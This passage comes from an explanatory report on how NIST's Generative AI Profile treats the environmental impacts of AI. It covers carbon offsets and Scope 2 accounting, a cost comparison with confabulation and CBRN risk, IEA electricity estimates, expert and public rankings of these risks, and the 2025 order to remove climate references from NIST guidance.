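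Swinfield and colleagues attribute the gap to biased choices of comparison areas and unrealistic models of future deforestation. The projects' predicted losses were based on past deforestation in comparison areas, which were often easier to reach and less forested to begin with. At one project in Peru, the average travel time was 25.5 hours inside the project and 13.8 hours in its comparison area, so loggers and farmers would probably have reached the comparison area first. Across 17 projects, the comparison areas lost a median of 0.69 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.41 percent in the researchers' better-matched areas, but the difference was not statistically significant.

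Carbon credit companies have replied that outside researchers miss local threats to the forests. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested that objection on 23 projects. Overall, these had claimed 3.9 times the estimated effect, although five had claimed too little. When the researchers added a hypothetical hidden threat as influential as accessibility, the strongest factor they had measured, 13 projects had still claimed too much. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share several authors and much of their data. They also cover an older generation of projects whose methods are being replaced, so a buyer can't apply the 10.7 figure to every credit on sale today.

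Some researchers conclude that companies should stop buying most offsets. Joseph Romm, who led a review that Oxford's Smith School summarized, uses the term "junk offsets" for those that don't permanently remove and store carbon. Removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, so buyers don't have to guess how many trees someone would have cut down without the offset. Planting trees also removes carbon dioxide, but the trees can burn and release it. 10 New Insights in Climate Science, an annual research review, warns that land can remove less carbon than many climate plans assume, and that nature-based removals cannot reliably replace cuts in fossil fuel emissions.

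### Clean power and the two carbon totals

Companies can also buy clean electricity, which addresses the largest source of emissions from running a model. They report the emissions from purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, in two ways. The location-based total uses the average carbon intensity of the local grids. The market-based total gives a company credit for contracts and certificates that let it claim clean power.

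Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* of June 2026 gives both totals for Alphabet, Google's parent company, for 2025.

| Region | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11,669,400 | 783,700 | −93% |
| Asia Pacific | 2,246,900 | 1,882,600 | −16% |
| World | 15,148,700 | 2,815,000 | −81% |

Alphabet also reports that it obtained 100 percent of its electricity from renewable sources. It calculates that share globally and annually, so a surplus in one place can make up for a shortage in another. S&P Global (2026) puts the carbon-free share of electricity at Google's data centers in Asia-Pacific as low as 13 percent. The gap between location-based and market-based totals can be even wider. Meta (2025) reported 5,967,348 tonnes for 2024 by the location-based method and 1,358 by the market-based one.

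The location-based total is the better guide to the grids a company relies on, but it excludes credit for helping to build a wind farm. The market-based total includes that credit, but it can also include credit for certificates from plants that would have run anyway, which is the additionality problem again. Ernst & Young notes that clean power can also be counted twice outside Europe, because other customers may include the same power in their grid average.

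Contracts therefore have the strongest case when they finance new plants in the same region as the data center and cover the hours when it runs. In 2025 Google began using certificates that match clean power to its consumption hour by hour, in line with a proposed change to the main accounting rules. Trellis reports that these certificates are meant to encourage storage and steady sources such as geothermal and nuclear power. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* lists contracts signed in 2025 for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy, but warns that actual generation may differ.

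In the same report, Google claims 58 million tonnes of "avoided" emissions in 2025. That is almost twice Alphabet's total reported emissions for the year, which were about 31 million tonnes including the supply chain and location-based electricity. Google compares its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action, so the figure depends on that scenario, just as a forest credit depends on its comparison area.

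### A short greenwashing checklist

- Ask for both Scope 2 totals, and for emissions before any offsets.
- Look up each credit in its public registry. Check the project, the year and whether the company has retired the credit so that nobody can resell it.
- Find out who chose the baseline and whether an independent party measured the results afterwards.
- Check where and when the clean power was available, and whether the contract helped to build the plant.
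- Look for missing categories. ESG Dive notes that the total Google uses for its climate goals leaves out some of Alphabet's food and other purchases.
- For water "replenishment", check that the project is in the same watershed as the data center.
- Read the auditor's letter. Ernst & Young gave Alphabet only limited assurance, which involves much less checking than a full examination, and did not review the rest of the environmental report.

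## How much weight to give environmental impacts beside weapons and false output

NIST lets each organization rank the twelve risks. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its magnitude, and the three risks compared here differ widely on both. Environmental harm is almost certain, but each answer adds only a little of it, spread over many people. Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons is improbable but could be catastrophic. Confabulation is frequent and usually does little harm, though a false answer about a drug dose can kill someone.

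### A worked comparison

The invented model from the earlier sections gives 10 million answers a day at 0.3 Wh each. It uses 1,095 MWh a year, which produces 438 tonnes of CO2 at 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh. The table puts a price on those emissions and on the other two risks. All the prices and probabilities are assumptions, chosen to show how the ranking works.

| Risk | Assumption | Expected cost per year |
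|---|---|---|
| Environmental impacts | 438 tonnes, each doing $200 of damage | $87,600 |
| Confabulation | One answer in 10,000 causes a $10 loss | $3.65 million |
| CBRN, low guess | A one in 1 billion chance of a $10 trillion disaster | $10,000 |
| CBRN, high guess | A one in 100,000 chance of the same disaster | $100 million |

The $10 trillion represents a million deaths at $10 million each. CBRN can rank first or last, depending on a probability that nobody can measure. Testers can find out whether a model gives useful instructions, but not how many people would try to use them or how many would succeed. Even an organization that applies NIST's definition carefully will have to assume a probability for CBRN, and it should write that assumption down.

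The comparison between emissions and confabulation is firmer because both grow with the number of answers, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on how busy the service is. Confabulation costs about 42 times as much here, but heavier tasks can reverse the order. If each request used 300 Wh instead of 0.3 Wh, as a long agent task might, emissions would cost $87.6 million a year and confabulation would still cost $3.65 million. In practice, an agent's errors would probably cost more too, because an agent acts on them. The table also omits water, noise and local air pollution, which can matter more than carbon to a data center's neighbors.

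The right order for these risks depends on who is ranking them. A company that rents a chatbot for customer service can do little about CBRN risks, since its supplier controls the main safeguards and anyone can use the same model elsewhere. It should probably put confabulation first. The developer of a powerful new model has good reason to put CBRN first. A company building a data center with its own gas turbines should rank environmental impacts near the top.

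### How much electricity AI uses worldwide

The most widely used global totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reported that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 percent of world demand.

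AI accounts for only part of this. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), projects that between 2025 and 2030 electricity use will triple at AI-optimized data centers and grow by 40 percent at conventional ones. Combining those growth rates with the 485 and 950 TWh totals gives an approximate split.

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized data centers | 170 TWh | 510 TWh |
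| Conventional data centers | 315 TWh | 440 TWh |
| AI share | 35% | 54% |

The split is by type of data center, so it is only a rough guide to AI use. Some AI runs in conventional data centers, and AI-optimized ones also do work that isn't generative, such as ranking posts and advertisements.

These amounts are small compared with the world's total electricity use. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put data centers at about 1.5 percent of global consumption in 2024. Global electricity demand grew by 3 percent in 2025 while data center demand grew by 17 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That implies a share of about 1.7 percent in 2025, with AI-optimized centers at roughly 0.6 percent. The IEA expects data center emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be only about 2 percent of the power sector's total.

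Ordinary chatbot use explains little of the growth in data centers' electricity use. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. The agency also estimates that known uses of AI could save 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, far more than data centers use. But these savings depend on industries overcoming the barriers to adoption, and energy saved in a factory doesn't reduce a data center's effects on the people who live beside it.

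Global percentages also don't show how concentrated the demand is. An impact that is very small worldwide can be large for one grid, river or neighborhood. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### What commenters told NIST in 2024

NIST lists about 80 comments on the April 2024 draft of the Profile, none of them from an environmental organization. The comments came from technology companies, trade groups, universities, individuals, and organizations on both sides of the argument over AI risk. Commenters included METR, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which work on severe risks from advanced AI, as well as Queer in AI, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

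The environmental category seems to have attracted little discussion. The most direct comment on it is a footnote in a letter from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies. SIIA (2024) argued that eleven of the twelve risks fit the qualities the AI RMF uses to describe trustworthy AI, such as safety, reliability and privacy. It called "Environmental" the outlier and recommended handling it separately.

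Other criticism was about the list as a whole. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF. EPIC (2024) also proposed a thirteenth risk, data degradation, in which AI-generated material spoils the data used to train later models. Its summary of its comments doesn't mention the environmental category. Like Murray and colleagues, SIIA thought NIST had marked too many actions as "foundational", and wanted the actions matched to each system's risk.

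These comments don't amount to a debate over whether environmental impacts belong beside CBRN. Arguments about their relative weight come mostly from a wider dispute over which AI risks to put first. One side, often called the ethics side, prioritizes existing harms, while the other, often called the safety side, prioritizes severe risks from advanced AI. Many people hold both concerns.

### Present harms and severe harms

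The strongest ethical argument for including environmental impacts is that the harm is already happening and measurable. It also falls partly on people who never chose to use the product. Families near the Southaven turbines breathe the same air whether or not they have ever used Grok. Leaving them out of a risk list because a worse disaster is imaginable would give the people with the least say less protection than anyone else.

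A certain harm can still be small, however. AI-optimized data centers use 0.6 percent of the world's electricity, which makes them a small part of the climate problem. Environmental law also already covers power plants, while most of the risks on NIST's list have no such existing coverage. The Southaven case weakens this legal argument, because it took a lawsuit to challenge turbines that had allegedly run without permits, and risk management is supposed to catch such problems earlier.

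The safety side objects that a flat list hides differences in severity. A manager who sees twelve equal headings may split the budget evenly among them, though one covers mass death and another covers electricity use. This is a fair criticism of the list, but it applies much less to the suggested actions. NIST tagged 31 of these for CBRN and only four for environmental impacts, so anyone who works through the tables will spend far more time on weapons than on energy.

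Critics also complained that NIST played down CBRN risks by relying on research that found models gave minimal help with biological attacks. They pointed out that the researchers had tested models offered through a company's interface, where the company can block dangerous requests. The result was therefore weak evidence about models that people can download and modify.

Developers' statements have since strengthened this complaint. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is a good reason for NIST to rewrite the CBRN entry, but not much of a reason to cut the environmental one, since its four actions take very little attention away from weapons.

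### Harm from a model's behavior and the cost of running it

A third view is that environmental impacts are a different kind of problem and should be managed separately. Confabulation and CBRN assistance occur in a model's answers, so testers can look for them by asking questions, and developers can reduce them by changing how the model responds. A model whose answers were always truthful and harmless would still use electricity, and testers could not measure how much by questioning it.

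Researchers often separate environmental impacts from harmful output without arguing for the separation. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for harm from language models, sorts harms by the stage at which they begin. It puts environmental impact before deployment, alongside leaks of training data and exploitative annotation work, and hallucination among the harms of direct output. This leaves out the energy a model uses after its release.

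The practical case for separation is strong, because different staff hold the data and the remedies are things like hardware, siting and power contracts. The conceptual case is weaker, because the AI RMF's explanation of risk, which SIIA's own letter quotes, includes harm to "the environment, and the planet". NIST didn't accept the separation. In the final Profile it linked every risk to the qualities of trustworthy AI, as SIIA had wanted, but it included environmental impacts, which it placed under "safe" and "accountable and transparent".

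Moving responsibility for environmental impacts to a sustainability department also has a drawback. The product team chooses the model, the length of its answers and whether to use an agent, and those choices largely determine how much energy the product uses. A sensible compromise is to let facilities or procurement staff supply the measurements while the product team remains responsible for the decision.

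### How experts and the public rank the risk

The largest recent comparison is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning, then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in areas they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or environmental devastation across a continent.

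They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the five most severe risks included weapons and cyberattacks (a 21 percent chance of catastrophe) and false information (12.8 percent), but not environmental harm. With mitigation, weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12 percent, the same as environmental harm, and false information fell below 10 percent.

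So the panel did not consider environmental harm one of the worst risks, but expected a substantial chance of catastrophe to remain after ordinary precautions. One participant attributed this to the energy that large models and data centers would continue to consume.

The 12 percent figure warrants caution because only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any of the 24 risks, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. Specialists in a risk may also worry about it more than others do, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

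The definition of catastrophe may also have raised the figure. The IEA's projection implies that data centers now emit about 175 million tonnes a year. At the $200 per tonne assumed earlier, five years of those emissions would do $175 billion of damage, enough to pass the financial threshold without any single disaster. AI's share of that damage would be about $60 billion at today's level, and its share is growing. One expert could have reached "catastrophic" by adding up ordinary emissions, while another, rating weapons, could have pictured a million deaths, so equal percentages don't show that the panel thought the two outcomes equally bad.

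Public opinion is harder to compare. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States, who saw scenarios involving a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of hallucinations, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. The survey left out "resource demands" because they rarely show up in a single conversation, so it can't rank environmental harm. Users might overlook that harm for the same reason. People do worry about it when asked directly. The IEA says surveys increasingly find public concern about AI's effects on the environment, jobs and the economy.

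Classification schemes differ on whether to include environmental impact. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compared their auditing firm's categories with 18 outside frameworks and concluded that environmental impact had the "cleanest cross-framework convergence". Their table shows matches in only four of the 18: NIST's Profile, the OECD's AI principles, the MIT AI Risk Repository and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. All four matches are close, which may be what "cleanest" means, but bias and privacy each have close matches in at least ten frameworks.

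The table probably undercounts matches. It shows none with the AI RMF, although Measure 2.12 is about environmental impact, and none with the EU's AI Act, although the Act requires some developers to document energy consumption. Still, it shows no match with any of the seven laws and standards in the group that auditors use for compliance, so a company that follows only those could easily miss environmental impacts.

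The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, had a section on risks to the environment. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable systems, and its chapters on wider social effects cover jobs and human autonomy rather than the environment.

### The instruction to remove climate change

The political argument is about whether environmental impacts belong in federal AI guidance at all. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the Profile. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

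The administration presented this as a defense of free speech, saying that AI bought by the government should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". That reasoning clearly applies to misinformation and diversity, but much less to electricity use. The part of the plan on power supply is more relevant. It rejects "radical climate dogma" and treats environmental permitting as an obstacle to building data centers and the power plants they need.

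Critics reply that a voluntary framework censors nobody, and that deleting a term from it won't reduce emissions. They also warn that companies at home and abroad will trust NIST's technical advice less if each administration edits it for political reasons. Supporters of the deletion can answer that the 2024 text reflected the previous administration's priorities. That is true of the executive order, but energy and water use are physical quantities that a company can measure whatever its view of climate policy.

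The instruction names the AI RMF, not the Profile, and section 2.5 of the Profile never uses the words "climate change". Read literally, the instruction does not affect the environmental entry. Read more broadly, it could still apply to the entry through the parent framework. Three of the four environmental actions belong to Measure 2.12, so if NIST removed that subcategory from the AI RMF, those actions would have no place in the structure.

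Both documents still appeared to be in use in their original form in mid-2026. Galdon Clavell and colleagues' July taxonomy lists environmental impacts as the fifth of the Profile's twelve risks. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who describe European rules as in force since August 2, also treat the AI RMF and the Profile as current guidance. NIST updated the Profile's web page in April 2026, but that doesn't establish that the document changed, and the July taxonomy suggests that the list of risks did not. It is unconfirmed whether NIST issued a revision between August and December, so an organization writing a policy should cite the edition it used by number and date.
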